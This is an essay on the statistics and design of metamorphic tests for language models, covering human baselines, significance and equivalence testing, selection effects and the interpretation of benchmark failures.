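*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) used pairs of questions about everyday situations that differ only in a supposedly neutral word, which none of these three cases did. In one question, the solver reads "The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove" and chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people said so. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% answered "colder".

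Most testers would surely have called this noun incidental. If a model had failed on the stew after succeeding on the coffee, they might have concluded that it did not understand heating. The human result rules out that conclusion unless one would also draw it about people. It also raises a question about the item, because stew belongs on a stove much more than coffee in a cup does. People may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, just as readers look for a reason the small kiwis are mentioned.

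Across all the scenarios, people were right only 71% of the time. To check whether carelessness explained the errors, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and later repeated the questions each person had missed. (The paper gives this group's size as both 70 and 49.) Each question had two options, so someone who had guessed would get about half of the missed questions right the second time. The researchers report that an earlier error multiplied the odds of another error by 3.84, and that people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

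This is good evidence that many errors came from a stable reading of the question. The exact figure is harder to interpret because it compares earlier errors with earlier successes, but the paper mentions repeating only the questions people got wrong. Repeating a question can also suggest to people that their first answer was wrong, though that would lead them to change their answers more often, making the errors look less stable than they are.

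### Who should take the test?

Whom to test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model lacks an ability most adults have, the sample should resemble most adults. If the claim is that a model lacks clinical reasoning, the sample should be clinicians, since we can't learn about the change from a layperson who fails both versions. In general, people need to do fairly well on the source items, because a group that solves 20% of them can't lose more than 20 points.

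*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, and averaged each group separately. This is better than a single "human" score, though 12 people is a small sample for a whole profession. Familiarity matters as well as education, and *ARCANA* (2026), a set of visual analogy puzzles, warns that its human accuracy may vary between populations because solvers need to recognise what the pictures refer to.

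People may also have seen the source items before, which would inflate their score on those items and exaggerate their drop. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) asked 471 people whether they already knew each of four trick questions and separately reports the errors of those who did not. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared published stories with newly written ones and found no difference for people or models. For people, the data are evidence of no difference, because they were between four and five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

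### Assigning the versions

Nobody should see both versions of an item, because people remember their first answer, or spot the change and realise what the test is about. A simple arrangement is to split the item pairs into two halves and assign people at random to two groups. The first group gets the source items from one half and the variants from the other, and the second group gets the reverse. Everyone then answers questions of both kinds, and each item has answers in both versions. A model can answer both versions of every item, as long as each question starts a new conversation.

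The order of the questions should also be random, so that tiredness does not affect one version more than the other. This is a concern in long tests like the one in *AwarenessBench*, which could take people up to five hours. Webson and colleagues gave each person only one test question, followed by four control questions, because even one earlier item might have taught the person what the researchers wanted.

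Models and people should get the same instructions and worked examples. If people have practice trials with feedback, the prompt should contain the same trials with their answers. The tester must also decide whether people may reread the text, write notes or use a calculator, and then give the model a comparable opportunity, for example by letting it write out its steps. A time limit can make people fail questions they could otherwise solve, and an output limit can do the same to a model.

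### Keeping people honest and attentive

Careless answers pull every score towards chance, which shrinks the drop in human scores between versions. Webson and colleagues paid participants $0.50 plus $0.10 for each correct answer, but still excluded 93 of 597 for finishing all five questions in under about 33 seconds. Including them would have reduced the gap in scores between sensible and misleading instructions from 51 points to 35. A model compared with the full sample would have seemed unusually sensitive to instructions.

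Excluding participants too strictly can bias the results. Among people who made no mistakes on the control questions about the misleading tasks, median inference accuracy under misleading instructions was zero. These people were probably the most literal readers, so analyzing only them would have favored that result. Webson and colleagues therefore kept the others in their main analysis. The safest practice is to set the exclusion rule before collecting data, base it on speed and very easy questions, leave those questions out of the score, and report results with and without the excluded people.

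Researchers now have to check that their participants are people, or at least that they are not copying answers from a chatbot. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a cluster of participants whose answers matched models' answers unusually closely, and found none. A handful of such participants would hardly form a visible cluster, so the check mainly rules out large-scale contamination. Their main data came from January 2025, before AI agents made the problem worse. Supervised sessions are slower and more expensive but give much better protection.

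### How many people and how many items?

Comparing two drops involves four scores, and the error in each adds to the uncertainty of the comparison. If all four scores are near 75% and each rests on 100 independent answers, the difference between the drops is uncertain by about 17 points either way. About 950 answers per score would reduce this to 5.5 points. Using the same items in both versions also reduces the uncertainty, because an unusually hard item then lowers both scores. Several answers from the same person, or to variants of the same template, reduce it less than the same number of independent answers.

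Adding more people can't make up for having too few items. Testing a thousand people on ten pairs of questions would measure the effect of those ten changes very precisely, but would not show whether other changes of the same kind have the same effect. Conversely, one answer per item does not show how much people differ. The five testers in *AffToM* first answered 30 shared questions and largely agreed on them, but each then answered a separate set of 50, so a low score on one set could mean a weak tester or hard questions. In *PsycheMME* (2026), another test of social understanding in videos, five people answered the same 300 questions, and their scores ranged from 84.3% to 86.7%.

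The choice of summary statistic can hide a drop in human performance. In *ARCANA*, 69% of all human answers were correct, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. Suppose ten people try each item, and a change lowers each person's chance of success from 90% to 60%. The average falls by 30 points, but the share of items that at least two people solve stays above 99%. If a model's drop is averaged over single attempts, the human drop must be calculated the same way.

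*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how the human test differed from the model's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why. For a metamorphic test, the report should also show how much people's scores varied and human accuracy on each version of each item, since an average drop of 5 points may come from one broken item in twenty.

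### Subtracting the human drop

With both drops in hand, the comparison is

D = (model on source items − model on variants) − (people on source items − people on variants)

A positive D means that the change lowered the model's performance more than people's. The table uses real figures to show how much the result depends on the scale. The first row uses the student scores that Tam and colleagues cite for questions where "none of the above" is correct. The middle row comes from the experiment with 128 students described earlier, Klapproth's *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?* (2025). The last row uses Tam and colleagues' own results for DeepSeek-V3.

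| Solver | Ordinary questions (%) | "None of the above" correct (%) | Fall (points) | Fall (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students cited by Tam and colleagues | 61.4 | 41.8 | 19.6 | 0.80 |
| Klapproth's students | 75.0 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 25.1 | 1.64 |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For DeepSeek-V3, they fall from ln(0.908 / 0.092) = 2.29 to ln(0.657 / 0.343) = 0.65. The model's score fell 5.5 points more than that of the first group of students, or about a quarter more, but its log-odds fell about twice as much. If its log-odds had fallen by only 0.80, as that group's did, it would have scored 81.7%, a drop of 9.1 points. The model lost slightly less than Klapproth's students in points but considerably more in log-odds.

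These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The students and the model answered different questions, and the two groups of students differ from each other. In Klapproth's test, "none of the above" was correct on only 20 of the 30 questions in that version, and different students took each version.

Log-odds suit claims about difficulty because, in the item writers' formula, a change that makes a question harder by a fixed amount lowers everyone's log-odds equally. Claims about consequences are better made in points, which count the extra errors users will meet. Near 100%, small changes in score produce large changes in log-odds. A fall from 99% to 98% is 0.70 in log-odds, almost as much as the first group of students lost, although a single misprinted question could cause it. Log-odds are undefined for a score of 100%. A tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results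 and mention it if the other scale would change the conclusion.

With answers to individual questions, a statistical model can do the subtraction and allow for differences between items. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* used one to compare ChatGPT-4 with people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Its interaction term measures whether sentence type affects ChatGPT-4 and people differently. ChatGPT-4 was right more often overall, at 80.3% compared with 76.1%, but the interaction was significant. ChatGPT-4 did better than people on grammatical sentences and worse on ungrammatical ones, which the overall averages don't show.

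A negative D can be a reason to suspect a model's result rather than credit it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* describes tests in which researchers removed information that people need. Human readers found many of the resulting questions difficult or impossible, but models kept much of their accuracy. A drop like the human one is reasonable when that information is gone. A model whose accuracy does not fall in the same way must be using something else, such as cues in the remaining words or a memory of the original.

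### When people are the wrong standard

Memory is the clearest case. People who have to keep a shuffled alphabet in mind will make errors that have nothing to do with analogies, while a model with the alphabet in its prompt doesn't have to remember it. Testers can remove this difference by giving people the text and some paper. If the drop in their scores then disappears, memory caused it, and the tester should not subtract it from the model's drop. People did well on the simplest letter puzzles when the new alphabet was printed above each problem, as we would expect if memory was the only obstacle.

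Most people score so low on some tasks that their scores can't drop much on the changed version. Testing experts can help, but for the hardest problems there may be too few experts, or none who can finish in a reasonable time. Testers can then compare the model with a conventional program, as in the planning tests, or rely on control items for each added step. Neither fully replaces a human comparison. For example, a program may be unaffected by a change that would make the problem harder for any solver that has to read it.

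Other tasks don't transfer to people at all, and *AwarenessBench* left out two of its categories for this reason. A human baseline is also useless when a change affects only how a text splits into tokens, because people would see the same text in both versions.

Human results are therefore better for detecting a flawed variant than for confirming a sound one. A large drop in human scores is strong evidence that the change was not neutral. If there is no large drop, the change was neutral for people, but the tester still has to check for demands that affect only the model. For example, students scored the same with their answer options in different orders, which supported the answer keys but did not show that order is harmless to a language model.

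*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* considers the objection that people are the only proper standard, since human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Its authors, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, accept that research has to start from human abilities, but deny that a system must work as people do to have an ability. A program that adds correctly by an unusual method can still add. This seems right, and it applies to errors too. A model may fail where no person would because its method is different, and testers need other questions to find out whether that method is general enough to count as the ability.

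### Does a human-like failure excuse a model?

If people and a model fail on the same variants, it seems unfair to hold those failures against only the model. *Language Models as Models of Language* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence, which leads us to excuse people's mistakes as slips but treat a machine's as proof that it understands nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* also warns against holding models to standards that humans would not meet. Studdiford and Lupyan apply this argument to the stew and similar items, and say that the usual standard would lead to the dubious conclusion that people don't really reason either.

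If people have an ability and still fail a variant, failing it does not prove that a solver lacks the ability. But one can also accept that failure shows a lack of ability and reject the assumption that people have it. Perhaps most people have no general grasp of heating that applies equally to coffee and stew, only habits tied to familiar situations. Studdiford and Lupyan lean towards this view. They think both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns, so in their account the shared failure reflects a weakness in both.

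They support this with an experiment inside the models, in which they identified attention heads that responded mainly to the particular objects in a scenario and others that responded to its abstract structure. Switching off the first kind reduced the models' agreement with people much more than switching off the second. This is evidence about why the models resemble people, but nobody can run the same experiment on the participants, and a model trained on human writing might reproduce human errors for a different reason than people make them.

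Similar drops can have different causes. In a third version of Klapproth's test, "none of the above" was a wrong option on most questions, and scores fell further, from 75% to 44%. Students chose that phrase in more than half of their wrong answers. Models in the comparable control lost only about 6 points, and several tended to avoid the phrase. Because the students chose it too readily while the models didn't choose it readily enough, the human drop of 26 points does little to explain the model's drop of 25.

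A further, practical objection is that people who ask a system whether their dinner is getting cold want the right answer, even if their neighbours would get it wrong. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 87% and 90% on Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, compared with 71% for people, so the questions can be answered. Rakshit and colleagues ask when models should give idealised answers and when they should answer as people do. For arithmetic or medication, we plainly want the idealised answer. But a model that ignores what any listener would infer from a remark about who kissed whom may understand the remark less well than people do.

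A follow-up question can help separate these cases. Studdiford and Lupyan observe that people can step back and recognise their errors, though many defended them when asked to justify a choice. A tester could ask both groups where the stew is and then repeat the original question. Solvers who now answer "colder" had the knowledge but did not apply it. Those who answer "on the table" but still say "warmer" either lack the ability or understand the situation differently, and their explanations should help the tester tell which.

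## How much does a failed or passed relation prove?

Even with a correct answer key, equally difficult variants and people who do equally well on both versions, a model's result may be down to chance. Suppose that a model scores 80% on 100 source items and 77% on their variants. The 100 items are only a sample of the questions that the tester could have used, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary for this reason. For accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

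SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be from 72% to 88%. The score on the variants has a similar error. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the standard error of the drop would be about 5.8 points. A drop would then have to be at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, so the 3-point drop may well be noise.

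This formula can be badly wrong on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although 20 questions can't show that the model never makes mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual methods, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to dramatically understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

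### GSM-Symbolic with error bars

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran each model on 50 sets of 100 variants and emphasised how much its scores varied between sets. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, calculated how much variation to expect from chance alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on the 100 source items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 sets ranged from about 69% to 81%, within that interval. The scores were a little closer together than chance would predict, probably because every set came from the same 100 templates.

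Scores will spread out as a model's accuracy, p, falls towards 50%, whatever its method, because p(1 − p) is largest there. The wider spread that Mirzadeh and colleagues found on harder problems may therefore not be a sign that pattern-matching was becoming harder, as they thought.

The blog post then tested each model's drop with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if accuracy had not changed. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2. Llama-3-8B did significantly better. The tests used the published scores and could not detect errors in them. Gemma-7b's scores probably contain a copying error, and the re-run by Długosz and colleagues reversed the result for Llama-3-8B.

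The ICLR Blogposts analysis tested for a general decline using the largest model from each of seven families. These models scored lower on the variants, with a p-value of 0.047. With the smallest model from each family, the p-value was 0.078. This is weak evidence of a decline, especially since all the models answered the same 100 source items. By contrast, every model did significantly worse with the no-op clauses, which rules out chance as the explanation but not ambiguity in the clauses.

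### Comparing the same questions

A tester who has both answers to every question can do better than compare two averages. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 source items and one variant of each, with these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source item right | 720 | 80 |
| Source item wrong | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, as before. If the change had no effect, a question whose result differs between versions would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. McNemar's test therefore compares the 80 questions that went from right to wrong with the 50 that went from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is about √(80 + 50) / 1,000, or 1.1 points, so a 3-point drop is significant. Treating the two scores as independent would give an error of 1.8 points, and the drop would not be significant. *When LLMs get significantly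 worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for checking whether compressing a model has made it less accurate, because treating the scores as independent can hide a real loss.

Pairing does not make several variants of one template independent evidence. If each template has m variants, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n variants are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

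independent questions. With 100 templates, 50 variants of each and a correlation of 0.4, the 5,000 variants are worth about 243 questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.6 points, not the 0.6 that the simple formula gives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. A simple alternative is to calculate one drop per template and treat the 100 drops as the data. Writing more templates reduces the error much more than generating more variants of the old ones.

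### How much do answers change on their own?

Models often give different answers to the same text. Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 questions, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its results will differ between two runs on about 10 questions. A tester who runs each original and each variant once should therefore expect to find about five questions that the model solved in the original and failed in the variant, even if the change had no effect.

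Running the unchanged source items twice measures how often results differ even when the text stays the same. If 10% of results differ between those two runs, and 11% differ between source items and variants, there is little evidence that changing the items affects the results.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the tester ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many runs of each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same methods work for comparing source items with variants.

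However, repeated runs can't remove data noise. In one of Wang's examples, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the first could easily score higher than the second on another 100 questions.

### No significant drop does not mean no drop

A small test can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model's results differ on 10 of 100 pairs, with six changes from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The 2-point drop is not significant, but its standard error is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a drop of 7 points.

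To show that a change is harmless, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, such as 2 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

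Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of question pairs needed:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

If the two results differ on 10% of questions but the true overall difference is zero, a test needs about 1,550 pairs for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within a 2-point margin. A 5-point margin takes about 250 pairs. Many metamorphic tests are too small for either.

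Average accuracy can also stay about the same when many individual answers change. Singh compared two compressed versions of a Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. If a metamorphic test gave the same result, the relation would fail on more than one question in six, while average accuracy would hardly change. Some of those failures could be prediction noise, which is another reason to measure the noise floor.

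A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 in the analysis performed equivalently across the two languages within a margin of 10 points. This supports using either language for a rough comparison of difficulty, but the margin is too wide to show that language makes no difference.

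The tester must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards could be made wide enough for any result to count as equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that its results would satisfy, but rightly treats this only as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

### Questions chosen because the model solved them

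Testers often keep only the source items that the model solved, since a model can't lose an ability it never showed. This selection makes the score drop from the source items to the variants even when the change has no effect. In the example with 100 questions, the model solves about 80 on the first run, because it gets the 70 it always solves and 10 of the 20 uncertain ones. Only those 80 are kept, so its score on the source items is 100%. If the variants are equally difficult, it will again solve the 70 but only about five of the 10 uncertain ones, and its score will fall to 75 out of 80, or 93.8%.

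The effect is larger for weaker models. A model that always solves 40 questions, never solves 20, and solves the other 40 half the time would drop from 100% to 83.3%. A tester might conclude that the weaker model is much more sensitive to the change, when neither model is sensitive to it.

The size of this false drop depends on the noise floor. If two runs of the unchanged items disagree on a fraction f of them and the model's accuracy is a, the expected drop is f / (2a). For the first model, that is 0.10 / 1.60, or 6.3 points. The easiest remedy is to run the selected source items again and measure the drop from the new score.

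Selecting questions that a model failed has the opposite effect, because some of the failures were bad luck. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found both patterns in comparisons within the Llama and Qwen model families. Accuracy mostly fell on questions where it was initially high and mostly rose where it was initially low. Chance did not explain all of the changes, though, since Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

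### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, shows how much a result depends on the scoring rule. Under its strict rule, a model gets credit for one of the 136 families only if it answers all four variants correctly in all four tries at each. The five best models therefore averaged only 85.8%, although they were right on 96% to 98% of single tries.

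*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% under the strict rule. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% under the strict rule, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A model's strict score is lower than its single-try score unless all its errors fall in families where it never succeeds. If Astra's errors were independent and spread evenly over the questions, it would get 16 answers in a row right 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. If it failed some families completely and made no errors on the others, its strict score would be 97.8%. Its actual strict score of 92.4% is much closer to 97.8% than to 70%, so most of its errors must come from a small number of difficult families.

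The 97.8% therefore estimates how often the model will answer one question like these correctly, while the 92.4% estimates how often it can answer a small group of related questions without error.

The strict score does not predict how an AI agent would do on a long task with different steps. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps. If errors are independent and any error is fatal, a model fails most tasks of at least 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or at least 35 steps at 98%. For 16 unrelated steps, 70% is a better estimate of Astra's success rate than 92.4%.

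When the strict score is used to test a metamorphic relation, a model can lose credit because a variant confused it or because it slipped on a question it had already answered correctly. Comparing the strict score with how often the model repeats a correct answer when asked the same question again would separate these two causes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls the gap between solving at least one version of a question and solving all of them the reliability gap. Adding versions can widen this gap but cannot narrow it, much as requiring success in two option orders lowers a guesser's score.

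The choice of questions affects all these figures. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. If each model answered every question correctly 97% of the time, 46% of the questions would still qualify by chance. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months. Some of that could be the rise in scores expected when models are retested on questions selected for failures, although newer models have surely improved too.

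The selection also involved people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each starting question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That average should be compared with Astra's 97.8%, not its strict score, because even careful people would probably make at least one mistake in 16 answers.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability in use. Questions chosen because models fail them are good for finding faults. Estimating how often a particular user will get a wrong answer requires questions that match what that user asks, even if they reveal fewer new faults.

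### Passing without the ability

A model can satisfy a relation by being wrong in the same way every time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam without changing their answers, and accuracy fell by about 12 points. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave several different ones. A tester who checked only whether repeated answers agreed would score the models without a reasoning mode higher because they repeated their error more consistently. Requiring both answers to be correct avoids this.

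Correct answers can also come from memory. Once testers publish their variants, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not, so a pass becomes weaker evidence. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private for this reason. Generating fresh numbers from a published template gives less protection, because a model may have learned the formula for that one template. Such a model would solve every new version but might fail a different problem that needs the same ability.

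Some relations are too easy to pass. A program that always picks the longest option will choose the same answer however the options are ordered, without reading the question. One that answers "yes" to everything will satisfy any relation that requires the answer to stay the same. Testers can detect this problem by trying the relation on systems known to lack the ability. If those systems nearly always pass, a model's pass is very weak evidence that it has the ability.

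### How far should one result change your mind?

How much a result proves depends on how well the relation separates systems that have the ability from systems that lack it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and has decided in advance what size of drop counts as a failure. Suppose also that 80% of systems that lack the ability fail the test. Some systems that have it fail too, because of a faulty key, an extra demand or bad luck. The false-alarm rate is the share of capable systems that fail.

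By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model lacks the ability after it fails is

P(lacks | fails) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × false-alarm rate)

The table gives this probability, and the corresponding one after a pass, for two false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of lacking the ability after a failure (%) | After a pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 17 |
| 40% | 67 | 25 |

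With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a failure is 16 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it, so the odds that the model lacks the ability rise from 1:1 to 16:1. With a rate of 40%, a failure is only twice as likely, and the odds rise to 2:1. If the tester had instead started with a 20% chance that the model lacked the ability, the same failure would raise it to 80% with the 5% rate but only to 33% with the 40% rate, so the model would still probably have the ability.

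A relation that is too easy provides little evidence, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 5% of capable models fail it, and only 10% of models that lack the ability do. A failure again only doubles the odds that a model lacks the ability, and a pass lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%.

This formula requires the share of capable systems that fail. Audits instead report the share of violations that are false alarms, such as the 38% that Cho and colleagues did not consider real faults, so their figures can't be used directly. Testers can estimate the required share by testing people or programs known to have the ability, but those tests would miss a demand that affects only language models.

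More failures strengthen the case only if they could not all have the same innocent cause. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, four independent failures would raise the odds to 16:1, the same as one failure would with a rate of 5%. But if 50 variants share one ambiguous clause, a capable model may fail all 50 because of it, and those failures may be hardly better evidence than a single one.
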